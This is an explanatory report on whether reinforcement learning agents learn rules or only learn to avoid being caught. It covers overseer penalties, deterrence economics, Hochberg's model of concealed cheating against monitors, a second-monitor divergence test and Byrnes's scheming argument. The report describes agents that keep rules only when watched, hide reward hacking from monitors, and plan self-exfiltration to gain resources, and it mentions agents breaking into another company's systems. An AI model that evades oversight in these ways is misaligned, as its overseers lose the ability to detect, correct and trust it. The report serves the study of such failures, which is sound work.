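# How learning agents acquire rule-following from human approval and disapproval

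## Background: reward, disapproval and what an agent can learn from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number, and training makes actions that lead to a high number more likely and actions that lead to a low one less likely, so designers do not have to specify the right action for every situation. The number often comes from the task itself, such as the score in a game. It can also come from people, who press a button, rate an answer or frown, and it can then reflect whether anyone objects to how the agent got its result, which a score leaves out. This makes it possible to teach rules, meaning requirements on how an agent acts that apply whether or not breaking them would help with the task. It is much less clear whether an agent taught this way learns the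 rule or only something that resembles it while people are watching.

### A warehouse robot and the basic terms

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation. For example, the agent might be a robot that carries parcels from a loading bay to a packing station. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is and whether the camera above it is on. An *action* is a move the robot can make in that state. The robot's *policy* is its learned way of choosing actions in each state, which may be a simple look-up table or a large neural network.

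The robot can reach the packing station by the main corridor, which takes 12 steps, or by a short cut, which takes 4. The short cut runs through an aisle where people work, and a site rule forbids it. The robot earns 50 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per step. Its overseer is the person or system that can judge, correct or stop it. If the overseer catches the robot in the aisle, the robot loses another 30 points, called the *penalty*. The route lengths are invented, but the point values come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test puzzles for learning agents. One of the puzzles takes place in a warehouse corridor where staff sometimes have to stop the robot before it hits a worker.

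The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ set to 1, the corridor returns 50 − 12 = 38 points and the short cut returns 46, or 16 if the penalty is applied. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the agent aims for the highest *expected* return, the average over everything that might happen.

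Many agents learn by estimating that average for each choice. The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After each experience, the agent moves its estimate part of the way toward what it just observed. Suppose the robot values the short cut at 46, takes it, and ends up with 16. If it moves its estimate halfway, the new value is 31, which is below the corridor's 38, so it takes the corridor next time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of its practical pitfalls. The distinction matters for the robot because it loses 1 point on the step before the aisle whichever way it then turns, and only the later rewards differ.

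Delay also makes learning harder. If the overseer reviews the footage at the end of a shift and deducts 30 points, the robot has to work out which of several hundred moves caused the deduction, a problem called *credit assignment*. Some methods for training language models handle it crudely. They sample a group of complete attempts at one task, compare the totals, and reinforce every step of the better attempts, including the bad steps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, saw this effect in a boat race where each arrow tile, entered clockwise, is worth 3 points. Their models moved back and forth over a single tile, and a run that completed most of a lap earned about the same total as a run that did this from the start.

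### Judging the result and judging the conduct

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) separates outcome supervision, which reveals only the total reward for a complete run, from process supervision, which gives a reward at each step. This distinction is about timing, and it is easily confused with another about what is being judged. An overseer who watches a whole delivery and then gives a single thumbs-down because the robot cut through the aisle is judging conduct, even though the signal comes only at the end. Points for every metre gained arrive at each step but measure only progress. For teaching rules, what is judged matters more than when the judgement arrives. A reward that counts only parcels and steps does not depend on whether the robot cuts through the aisle, and under that reward the short cut scores higher, 46 to 38.

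Engineers who add step rewards usually want to speed up learning without changing which action is best. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that whether they succeed depends on how the step rewards rank actions by cumulative value, not on the score of any single step. If the step rewards reverse the original ranking, an agent that maximises them does worse on the final outcome. When following a rule lowers the agent's task reward, the penalty for breaking it is meant to reverse the ranking. A penalty of 5 points would leave the short cut worth 41, still more than the corridor. The penalty must exceed 8 points to make the robot take the corridor, and must be larger still if the overseer misses some violations.

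Judging conduct is less reliable than judging outcomes. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, but sparse, since they give no direct information about which intermediate steps helped. Step-by-step scores are denser, but they usually come from another learned model, which can be biased and which the agent can learn to exploit.

### How approval and disapproval enter training

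An *approval signal* is any measured sign, used in training, that a person likes or dislikes what the agent did. In the most direct setup, a person has two buttons, one for good and one for bad, and the program treats each press as reward. But people react late, so a press that comes two seconds after the robot has left the aisle may count against the wrong move.

People often find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score one. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a system that showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which came closer to the goal. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from the answers, and the agent trained on its predictions. Around 900 judgements taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The person needed to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour, which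 makes the method practical but also fragile, because the predictor has to estimate the reward for the rest. When feedback stopped early in training, those estimates could be badly wrong. One agent playing the video game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, became widely known as the method behind the chatbot ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. A common way to fit the reward model assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88%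 when A leads by 2. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward higher scores, usually with a constraint that keeps it from moving far from where it started. RLHF is now one part of post-training, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check.

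A *grader* is a program that scores a model's output during training. For a coding task, it might run a set of tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. If one of the tests is wrong, code that passes it can receive a higher reward than correct code.

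Sensors such as a camera or a pressure mat in the aisle could also do the overseer's work, triggering the 30-point deduction with nobody present. Other sensors record people's *implicit feedback*, the reactions they give without meaning to teach, such as a worker's grimace as the robot rolls past or the brain response that follows when somebody notices a mistake.

The reward depends on what a person or device detected, whichever channel supplies it. If the robot crosses the aisle while the camera is off, the log will contain a fast delivery and a return of 46.

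### Three policies that look alike under observation

Suppose the robot has finished training and takes the corridor every time the camera is on. It may have learned to keep the rule, to keep the rule only when someone would notice a violation, or to do whatever the shift manager who scores it likes. On most days, the last also means taking the corridor, because the manager dislikes finding robots in the aisle. The table shows when a robot would behave differently depending on which of the three it had learned.

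| Situation | Keep the rule | Keep it when a violation would show | Do what the scorer likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on, strict manager scoring | Corridor | Corridor | Corridor |
| Camera off, manager sees only delivery times | Corridor | Short cut | Short cut |
| Camera on, hurried manager who praises speed by any route | Corridor | Corridor | Short cut |

The robot can learn the middle policy without being cunning, because the policy follows from the arithmetic above. Whether the camera is on is part of the state, so the robot estimates each route's value separately for the two conditions. The short cut is worth 16 with the camera on and 46 with it off, while the corridor is worth 38 either way. The robot picks the route with the higher estimate, so it takes the corridor when the camera is on and the short cut when it is off. The right-hand policy can also arise without cunning, though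 in a more capable system it may involve beliefs about what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Watching the robot for longer does not help if it is always watched under the conditions of the first row. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this as a theorem. Suppose that an evaluator sees behaviour in a finite set of situations, that agents can respond to some cue that correlates with being under evaluation, and that two policies agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. Then both policies give the evaluator data with exactly the same probabilities, so no analysis of that data can favour one over the other. The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, but it still shows that more tests of the same kind would not reveal which policy the agent follows.

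Santos-Grueiro adds a simulation in which agents cross a grid with lava. Visible guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time outside the test. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky short cut whenever guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 episodes under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Outside the test, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%, so the second agent failed nearly as often as the guardrails were missing. Santos-Grueiro specified that agent's policy in advance, so the simulation shows what such an agent would do but not how often training would produce one.

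The same paper also derives an upper limit on the gap between an agent's behaviour under evaluation and outside it. This gap, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, cannot exceed √(2I), where I is the information that the agent's observations give about whether it is being evaluated. If the robot has no way of telling whether the camera is on, I is zero, and its behaviour on camera is a fair sample of its behaviour off camera.

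In a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra drew a related three-way distinction. "Saints" want what their trainers want, "sycophants" want approval, and "schemers" have their own aims and behave well until they no longer need to. Schemers are more complex than the robot with the middle policy, which has no long-term aim, but they pose the same difficulty for the trainer. Cotra illustrates this difficulty with a made-up object, the "thneeb". A network that has seen only red thneebs of one shape may learn to recognise either the colour or the shape. It scores perfectly in training either way, and the trainer can find out which it learned only by testing it on a thneeb of another colour.

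*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on the coding agent, explains that motives matter in practice because those that produce the same behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour once the system is in use. The original essay argues that when the reward is flawed, the motive the developers intended earns less reward than its rivals, so training is less likely to select it. This disadvantage may not be decisive, because some policies are easier for training to find than others, and the optimists whom Cotra describes expect the easiest one that performs well to be roughly the one people wanted.

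Experiments on a small version of the warehouse problem show that the middle policy arises from ordinary training. In the "absent supervisor" grid of Leike and colleagues, a short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see which half. It loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is there. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the visible reward for an unwatched short cut as 47 and its true value, after the hidden penalty, as 17. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms for a million steps each, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was away.

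Çağatan and Zhao repeated the test with language models that read the grid as text. Before training, their models scored near the minimum on both measures. After training, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden one of about 25, in a run that ended before it had fully converged. A model that took the short cut in every unwatched episode would show this gap of about 15, because half the episodes are unwatched and in each the visible reward would be 30 points higher than the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, meaning that the model never tries the long way round. That explanation seems incomplete for this grid. The long way earns less visible reward when nobody is watching, so training would steer a model that did try it back to the short cut.

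*Parenting* (2019) reports the opposite result on a similar grid. The agent learned from human guidance through 50 queries, all made while the supervisor was present, and received no signal for what it did unwatched. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent kept to the good route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. This agent had never experienced an unpunished short cut, so the trials do not show whether it would have kept to the good route after discovering that a short cut was advantageous. Even so, two ways of teaching the same rule led to different policies. The question for the rest of this report is which of the three policies training produces, and which features of the signal, the penalty or the overseer determine that.

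## Theory: when a penalty makes rule-breaking unprofitable

The warehouse robot gains 8 points by cutting through the forbidden aisle, and most overseers miss some crossings. If the robot cannot tell in advance which crossings the overseer will notice, it has to weigh the gain against an average: the *detection probability* p multiplied by the penalty f. Breaking the rule pays when

g > p × f

where g is the gain. With a gain of 8 and a penalty of 30, the robot keeps to the corridor only if the overseer notices more than 8/30 of the crossings, or about 27%. An overseer who notices one crossing in five imposes an average loss of 6 points, and would have to raise the penalty above 40 to change the robot's choice.

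### Deterrence in economics

This inequality comes from the economics of crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. Economists then largely neglected the subject until the late 1960s, when Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources for something else. If Y is the income from the offence and U(x) is how much the person values an amount x, the expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. A fine that deters somebody with a good job may therefore fail to deter somebody with no legal income.

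Becker also noticed that catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If only the product p × f mattered, a government could save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously. Whether this works depends on people's attitude to risk. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that deterrence research finds the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's framework, this implies that offenders like risk. A standard reinforcement learning agent is risk-neutral because it maximises expected reward, so halving the detection probability and doubling the penalty leaves its best action unchanged.

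Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence just as missed violations do, because an agent that may lose points even when it keeps the rule has less to lose by breaking it. Polinsky and Shavell give the corrected condition as g > (1 − a − b) × p × f, where a is the chance of clearing a guilty party and b is the chance of penalising an innocent one. If the overseer reviews 30% of the robot's trips without error, the robot's expected loss for crossing the aisle is 9 points, which is enough to deter it. If the reviews clear 10% of the guilty trips and penalise 10% of the innocent ones, the difference in expected loss between crossing and not crossing falls to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points, and the short cut is worth taking again.

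So far, only the overseer has influenced the detection probability. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, let offenders spend money to lower it. The highest possible fine is then not always best, because this spending is itself a cost. Eric Langlais extended the model and found that harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crimes, so arrest figures can make a policy look successful when crime has risen.

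Becker's offender can respond to a threat before anyone carries it out, whereas a penalty in training works by changing the weights that produce the agent's behaviour. A sanction that changes neither the weights nor the agent's instructions may do little. For example, in the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one language-model agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending.

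### Four actions and what each one pays

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2026) extends the problem of avoidance to reinforcement learning. Developers who find a model cheating often change the training signal, which Hochberg calls a patch. The simplest patch withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. Hochberg analyzes mathematically when this patch removes the cheating and when it replaces it with cheating that the monitor catches less often.

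Concealment in this sense requires no intention. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests, which a monitor easily notices. It might instead write code that produces the right answers only for those tests, which a monitor is more likely to overlook. The second method counts as concealed cheating even if the agent does not know that a monitor exists.

In the model, the agent faces one task at a time, and a share q of the tasks has no legitimate solution. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task cannot be done. Honest work on a solvable task earns a reward of 1 and takes effort e. On an unsolvable task, honest work earns nothing, and the agent gives up with no loss of payoff. Any cheating reduces the agent's payoff by k, and concealing it reduces the payoff by a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability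 d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K. The agent may not know whether a task is solvable, so it assigns probability w to the task being unsolvable. Hochberg assumes training has taught the agent to estimate this probability accurately.

Suppose the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating. Both costs of cheating are 0.05, and honest effort costs 0.2. The table gives the average payoff of each action before any patch and under three patches. Under the third patch, the developer gives a reward of r = 0.9 for a report that a task cannot be done, checks a share σ of the reports, and gives no reward for any it finds to be false.

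| Action | No patch | Penalty if detected | No reward for cheating | Penalty plus paid reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | (1 − w)(1 − e) = 0.8(1 − w) | 0.8(1 − w) | 0.8(1 − w) | 0.8(1 − w) |
| Open cheating | 1 − k = 0.95 | 1 − d_O − k = 0.05 | −k = −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1 − c − k = 0.90 | 1 − d_K − c − k = 0.70 | −c − k = −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | r[1 − σ(1 − w)] = 0.9[1 − σ(1 − w)] |

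Before the patch, open cheating has the highest payoff on every task, including tasks the agent could easily solve. The penalty reduces the payoff for open cheating from 0.95 to 0.05, but reduces the payoff for concealed cheating by only 0.20.

All these payoffs are illustrative values that Hochberg assumed. He did not fit them to a language model, and his reanalysis of 266 published training runs does not estimate them. Negative payoffs, such as effort, matter only if they are part of the quantity that training maximises. If training rewards only test results, the agent's effort does not reduce its reward.

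### Where concealment wins

Concealed cheating pays more than open cheating when

d_O − d_K > c

that is, when the penalty it avoids exceeds the cost of hiding. In the example, 0.7 is far more than 0.05. Economists who write about *marginal deterrence* recommend larger expected sanctions for more harmful acts, so that people who offend anyway have a reason to choose the lesser offence. A penalty that depends on a single monitor can do the reverse. Here the cheating that developers find hardest to discover carries an expected loss of 0.2, and the cheating they find easily carries 0.9.

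On a task that the agent knows to be unsolvable, the alternative to cheating is to give up and earn nothing. The penalty removes cheating from such tasks only if concealed cheating pays less than zero, which requires

d_K > 1 − c − k

For the penalty to make concealed cheating unprofitable, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of it, but it catches 20%. Honest work on this task cannot earn the agent anything, so the agent is like Becker's offender with no legal income.

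When the task might be solvable, the agent compares 0.8(1 − w) for honest work with 0.70 for concealed cheating. The two are equal at

w₁ = 1 − (1 − d_K − c − k)/(1 − e) = 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 0.125

so the agent conceals wherever it thinks the task more than 12.5% likely to be unsolvable. At 10%, honest work pays 0.72 and wins. At 15%, it pays 0.68 and loses. Below the threshold, the penalty does what the developer hoped, because the agent used to cheat on these tasks and now works honestly. This is an important qualification to the idea that penalties only teach agents to hide.

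The threshold depends less on the particular costs than it may seem. If all three costs are zero, it equals d_K, and the agent conceals its cheating whenever the probability that the task is unsolvable exceeds the probability that the monitor catches concealed cheating. Raising the cost of honest effort makes concealed cheating more attractive. Once that cost exceeds d_K + c + k (0.3 in the example), concealed cheating is the best action even on tasks the agent is certain it could solve.

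The agent's behaviour also depends on how well it can recognise unsolvable tasks. An agent that always recognises them cheats and conceals it only on those tasks. An agent with no information has to treat every task alike, so w equals q for all of them. It works honestly on every task if 10% are unsolvable, but cheats on every task if 20% are, including the 80% it could have solved. Hochberg simulated the cases in between by giving a small neural network a noisy cue about each task. With moderate noise and his own parameter values, the network cheated and concealed it on 43% of the solvable tasks, compared with the 41% the theory predicted.

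A developer who wants to apply little pressure might penalise only some of the cheating that the monitor detects. In the example, this is worse than penalising all of it or none of it. Concealed cheating becomes better for the agent than open cheating once the developer penalises about 7% of detections (0.05/0.7), but honest work becomes better than concealed cheating on an easily solved task only above 50%. Between these two rates, concealed cheating is the agent's best action on every task.

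The drop in the monitor's flags overstates how much a full penalty reduces cheating. Suppose 30% of the tasks are unsolvable and the agent can tell which. Without the penalty, it eventually cheats openly on every task, and the monitor flags 90% of episodes. With the penalty, it works honestly on 70% of tasks and hides its cheating on the other 30%. The monitor flags a fifth of those, or 6% of all episodes. The penalty has therefore reduced flags by 93% but cheating by only 70%.

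### From payoffs to learning

Knowing which action pays best does not settle whether training will find it. Hochberg describes learning with the *replicator equation*, which biologists use for natural selection:

dy_a/dt = s λ y_a (u_a − ū)

Here y_a is how often the agent takes action a among tasks with a given w, u_a is that action's payoff, and ū is the average payoff of all four actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them. The learning rate is s, and λ is the share of tasks with that value of w. An action becomes more common while its payoff is above the average. Suppose the agent cheats openly on 98% of unsolvable tasks when the penalty begins, conceals its cheating on 1% and gives up on 1%. The average payoff is then about 0.056. The payoff of concealed cheating is 0.644 above this average, so its share grows quickly relative to its current size. The payoff of open cheating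 is only 0.006 below the average, so its share hardly declines at first.

The time until concealed cheating overtakes open cheating is

τ = ln(y_O/y_K) / [s q (d_O − d_K − c)]

where y_O/y_K is the ratio of open to concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks when the penalty begins. The logarithm means that rarity gives little protection. Increasing the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the wait.

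Real training algorithms follow this equation only approximately. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that one simple learning rule matches it in the limit of continuous time, under certain conditions. Many modern methods give each action a score, convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and adjust the scores by gradient ascent, which takes small steps in the direction that raises expected reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that this procedure only resembles the replicator equation. Natural gradient ascent, a variant that rescales each step, reproduces the equation, and *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) uses the same connection to derive an update rule for neural networks.

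Under ordinary gradient ascent, an action's score changes in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so a rare action gets very little reinforcement. In Hochberg's simulations, concealed cheating that began at a frequency of 1% took over after a median of 250 updates. The median rose to 1,950 updates at 0.3% and 18,450 at 0.1%, where 7 of 20 runs were still free of concealed cheating after 20,000 updates. Adam, a widely used optimiser, greatly shortened these delays. A penalty might work for a whole training run even though concealed cheating would earn more reward, because the agent almost never tries it.

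But the comparison with natural selection may understate the risk. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient-based training moves behaviour toward higher reward and can produce new ways of evading the monitor.

Early success may also be temporary. In simulations where 30% of the tasks were unsolvable and the agent had no cue to tell which ones, it at first came to work honestly on nearly every task. Concealed cheating was rare by then, but it later took over.

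### Larger fines and more monitors

Withholding the reward is a mild penalty, so the obvious response to persistent cheating is to add a fine of φ times the reward. In the example, concealed cheating then yields 0.7 − 0.2φ, while giving up on an unsolvable task yields zero. The fine must therefore exceed 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times the reward to make concealed cheating worse than giving up. A smaller fine leaves concealed cheating profitable and widens its advantage over open cheating, which the monitor catches more often. At φ = 3, concealed cheating yields 0.1 and open cheating yields −2.65.

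False alarms raise the required fine. If the monitor also flags 5% of honest episodes, an agent that honestly gives up loses 0.05φ on average, and the fine must exceed 0.7/(0.2 − 0.05), or about 4.7 times the reward. With a fine that large, the agent loses about 0.23 per task when it honestly gives up, and its payoff for honestly solving a task drops from 0.8 to about 0.52. If the monitor flags honest work as often as it flags concealed cheating, no fine is large enough to stop concealment on unsolvable tasks. The developer also has to know d_K to set the fine, and cannot infer it from the monitor's flags alone.

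These calculations allow only one kind of concealment, which reduces the agent's return by a fixed amount and leaves a fixed chance of detection. Malik's argument suggests that this makes fines look more effective than they are. Suppose the agent could also use a better disguise that reduces its return by another 0.1 and halves the chance of detection to 10%. With no fine, both disguises give an expected return of 0.7, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better one. With a fine of 3.5 times the reward, the expected return falls to zero with the original disguise but only to 0.35 with the better one. The fine would have to double, to 7 times the reward, before giving up became the better choice.

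Adding monitors helps in a different way, by raising the chance of detecting concealed cheating. Three monitors that each independently catch 20% of it together catch 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The expected reward for concealed cheating then falls to 0.41, and the agent works honestly on any task it thinks is less than 48.5% likely to be unsolvable, up from 12.5%. On tasks known to be unsolvable, concealed cheating remains more rewarding than honest work until there are eleven such monitors.

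Independence is a strong assumption, since monitors built from similar models may miss the same cheating. Hochberg represents this with a blind spot, a share of concealed cheating that none of the monitors can detect. If the blind spot is 15%, no number of monitors can catch more than 85% of concealed cheating, and it remains profitable on unsolvable tasks.

### Removing the reward for cheating

Developers can instead fix the flaw that made cheating profitable. For the coding agent, this could mean making the test files read-only and scoring its programs on tests it never sees. Cheating then earns no reward for passing tests, whether or not the monitor detects it. The net reward is −0.05 for open cheating and −0.10 for concealed cheating, so honest work or giving up is better at every value of w. The agent can be slow to stop cheating on unsolvable tasks, where cheating scores only 0.05 less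 than giving up, but training no longer favours concealment at any stage.

Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, which limits this approach. If the monitor finds only some ways of cheating, the others still earn their full reward after the repair, and training can shift the agent toward them. The model leaves this problem out by assuming that the repair removes the reward for all cheating. In practice, developers still need detection to find flaws in the tasks, but once they repair a flaw, exploiting it no longer earns a reward. Auditing the tasks can also reveal flaws that no agent has yet exploited.

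### Paying for honest reports

The developer may be unable to repair the unsolvable tasks, or may not know which ones they are. The third patch keeps the penalty and gives the agent another way to earn some reward on a task it cannot do. OpenAI announced a similar combination after its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

The idea has a precedent in law. Polinsky and Shavell describe an offender who faces a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, which makes the expected fine $100. If the authorities charge $99 to anyone who confesses, offenders will confess, and deterrence hardly changes. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that people who report themselves have no reason to spend anything to avoid detection. Hochberg's agent has committed no offence when it reports, but the payment removes the same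 motive for hiding.

The reward for reporting a task as impossible must exceed the 0.70 that the agent gets from concealed cheating. A reward of 0.9 also exceeds the 0.80 for honestly solving an easy task, so without checks the agent would report every task as impossible. Checks must deter false reports without discouraging an agent that is honestly unsure.

At the threshold derived above, w = 0.125, honest work and concealed cheating both yield 0.70. If a report also yields 0.70 there, the agent will work honestly when w is lower and report when w is higher, and there is no range of w in which concealment is best. Setting 0.9[1 − σ(1 − 0.125)] equal to 0.70 gives σ ≈ 0.254, so the developer should check about a quarter of the reports. The next table shows the agent's best action at this and other checking rates, depending on how likely it thinks the task is to be unsolvable.

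| Share of reports checked | Works honestly | Conceals cheating | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never | On every task |
| 15% | Below 3.7% | Never | Above 3.7% |
| 25.4% | Below 12.5% | Never | Above 12.5% |
| 50% | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 56% | Above 56% |
| 100% | Below 12.5% | 12.5% to 78% | Above 78% |

With too few checks, the agent stops attempting tasks it could probably solve. When the check rate is below about 11%, it reports even tasks it is certain it could solve. Too many checks make reporting risky for an uncertain agent, because a report that turns out to be wrong earns nothing even if the agent made it in good faith. Concealed cheating then has a higher expected reward than reporting.

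Even at the ideal rate, the agent reports some solvable tasks as impossible. It will report a task that it thinks is 20% likely to be unsolvable, and four out of five such tasks have a solution. In Hochberg's simulations at the ideal rate for his parameters, with reports rewarded from the start, no run ended with more than 0.6% concealed cheating. But the network reported 43% of the solvable tasks as impossible when its cue was moderately noisy, and 87% when the noise was greater.

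The ideal rate is also hard to find because it depends on how often the monitor misses concealed cheating. Suppose the developer checks 25.4% of reports, believing that the monitor catches 20% of concealed cheating, but it catches only 10%. Concealed cheating then earns 0.80 and is the best action on any task that is up to 56% likely to be unsolvable, unless the agent is certain that it can solve it. A smaller reward for reporting would require fewer checks but leave less room for this kind of error. At a reward of 0.75, the ideal rate is about 8%, but if the monitor catches only 10% of concealed cheating, reporting never earns as much as concealment, however many reports the developer checks.

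The scheme can also fail because of the order in which the agent learns things. The replicator equation assumes a separate policy for each value of w, and under that assumption reports eventually displace concealment. When Hochberg used one network for all tasks, 50 of 100 runs were still concealing after 8,000 updates, compared with 4 of 100 when separate networks handled solvable and unsolvable tasks. With the Adam optimiser, all 50 runs were still concealing. He thinks this probably happens because most training tasks are solvable, and on those a report is false and earns less reward than honest work. Training on them makes the network less likely to report at all, and concealed cheating becomes established on the unsolvable tasks before reporting can recover. Rewarding reports before introducing the penalty prevented this in 98 of 100 runs. A developer who starts rewarding reports only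 after discovering that a penalty has led to concealment may be too late.

### Testing for concealment with a second monitor

Falling flags from the training monitor are consistent with both removal and concealment, so Hochberg proposes a *divergence test*. A second monitor, which developers never use in training or in choosing between versions of the model, examines the same episodes. Suppose it detects concealed cheating with a higher probability d′_K, detects open cheating exactly as often as the first, and, like the first, never flags honest work. The expected gap between the shares of episodes that the two monitors flag is

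(d′_K − d_K) × κ

where κ is the share of episodes with concealed cheating. If the second monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating and the agent conceals on 30% of tasks, the training monitor flags 6% of episodes and the second flags 18%. The gap of 12 points would shrink to zero if the penalty had really removed the cheating. Hochberg's formula for the sample size gives about 72 audited episodes for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent concealed on only 3% of tasks, the audit would need about 720.

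Running the test separately on different groups of tasks would also check the theory. The monitors should agree on tasks the agent is confident it can solve and diverge on the rest. None of the experiments Hochberg reviews measured the detection probabilities and costs or tested for such a threshold.

The two monitors will disagree even when nothing is concealed if the second has more false alarms or is better at spotting open cheating, so interpreting a gap requires assumptions about both monitors. Even if the gap does reflect concealment, the penalty may not have caused it, since models can conceal cheating without having learned to from a penalty. Agreement between the monitors is even weaker evidence, because whatever hides the cheating from the first may also hide it from the second. An agent that can recognise an audit may also behave well while it lasts, like the agent in Santos-Grueiro's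 simulation that avoided the lava only when it saw guardrails.

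## Theory: learning the rule or learning not to be caught

Hochberg's agent hides its cheating because it benefits from doing so, and his model does not need to specify what the agent is trying to do. When an agent makes plans, its aims matter because they determine how it acts in situations that training never covered. Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the research organisation Astera, argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that the usual kinds of reward will give such an agent the wrong aim. A penalty for lying arrives only when somebody detects the lie, so the agent cannot tell it apart from a penalty for being caught lying. Byrnes therefore expects the agent to learn to avoid being caught.

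### Rewards that depend only on what shows

Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. The name comes from behaviorism, a school of psychology that studied outward behavior rather than thoughts and feelings. A game score is behaviorist, and so is the score from an RLHF reward model, which depends only on the text of the answer. A curiosity bonus is an exception because it rewards the agent for finding something new, and what counts as new depends on what the agent already knows.

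An agent can learn a rule from penalties only by sometimes breaking it. No overseer catches every violation, and borderline ones are especially easy to miss, so some violations earn more reward than keeping the rule. The rewards therefore only sometimes support "keep the rule" but always support "keep the rule unless nobody will notice." Byrnes thinks the agent's motivation will settle on the latter over a long training run.

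Byrnes expects this motivation to extend from small violations to very large ones. An agent *schemes*, in his usage, if it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm, even if no chance ever comes. His main example is an AI that would like to copy itself out of the laboratory and gather money and power elsewhere, because a copy with those resources would help with almost any goal. He admits that this part of the argument is not conclusive. It shows that escape would raise the reward, but reinforcement learning often fails to find the policy with the highest reward.

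The agent he has in mind, which he calls "brain-like AGI", does not exist yet. It would be as capable as a person and learn in roughly the way he believes brains do. It would also be *model-based*, meaning that it would predict where a plan leads and judge the result before acting, so it could choose a violation it had never tried.

In a later essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He predicts that the robot would develop something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than to pride in following them, with ruthlessness and deception underneath. He keeps the button secret because a robot that saw it would come to want it pressed and would eventually grab it. Hiding the button prevents this, but every reward still depends on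 what Byrnes notices. Nobody has run this thought experiment on the kind of agent he describes.

### What the warehouse robot learns

The warehouse robot shows how much of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose that the short cut now earns 10 points more than the corridor, a noticed crossing costs 50, and the overseer notices 90% of crossings. A robot that cannot tell when the overseer is watching values the short cut at

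10 − 0.9 × 50 = −35

compared with zero for the corridor, so it keeps the rule. A robot that can tell learns two values. The short cut is worth 10 − 50 = −40 on a watched trip and +10 on an unwatched one, so the robot keeps the rule only when the overseer is watching. Both robots have the same overseer and the same penalty, and they differ only in what they know.

| Policy | Watched trip | Unwatched trip | Average if 90% of trips are watched | Average if 99% are watched |
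|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short cut | −40 | +10 | −35 | −39.5 |
| Never take it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it only when unwatched | 0 | +10 | +1 | +0.1 |

The averages show that training strongly discourages crossing on every trip and only weakly encourages the exception. Raising detection from 90% to 99% cuts the exception's advantage to a tenth of its size but does not eliminate it.

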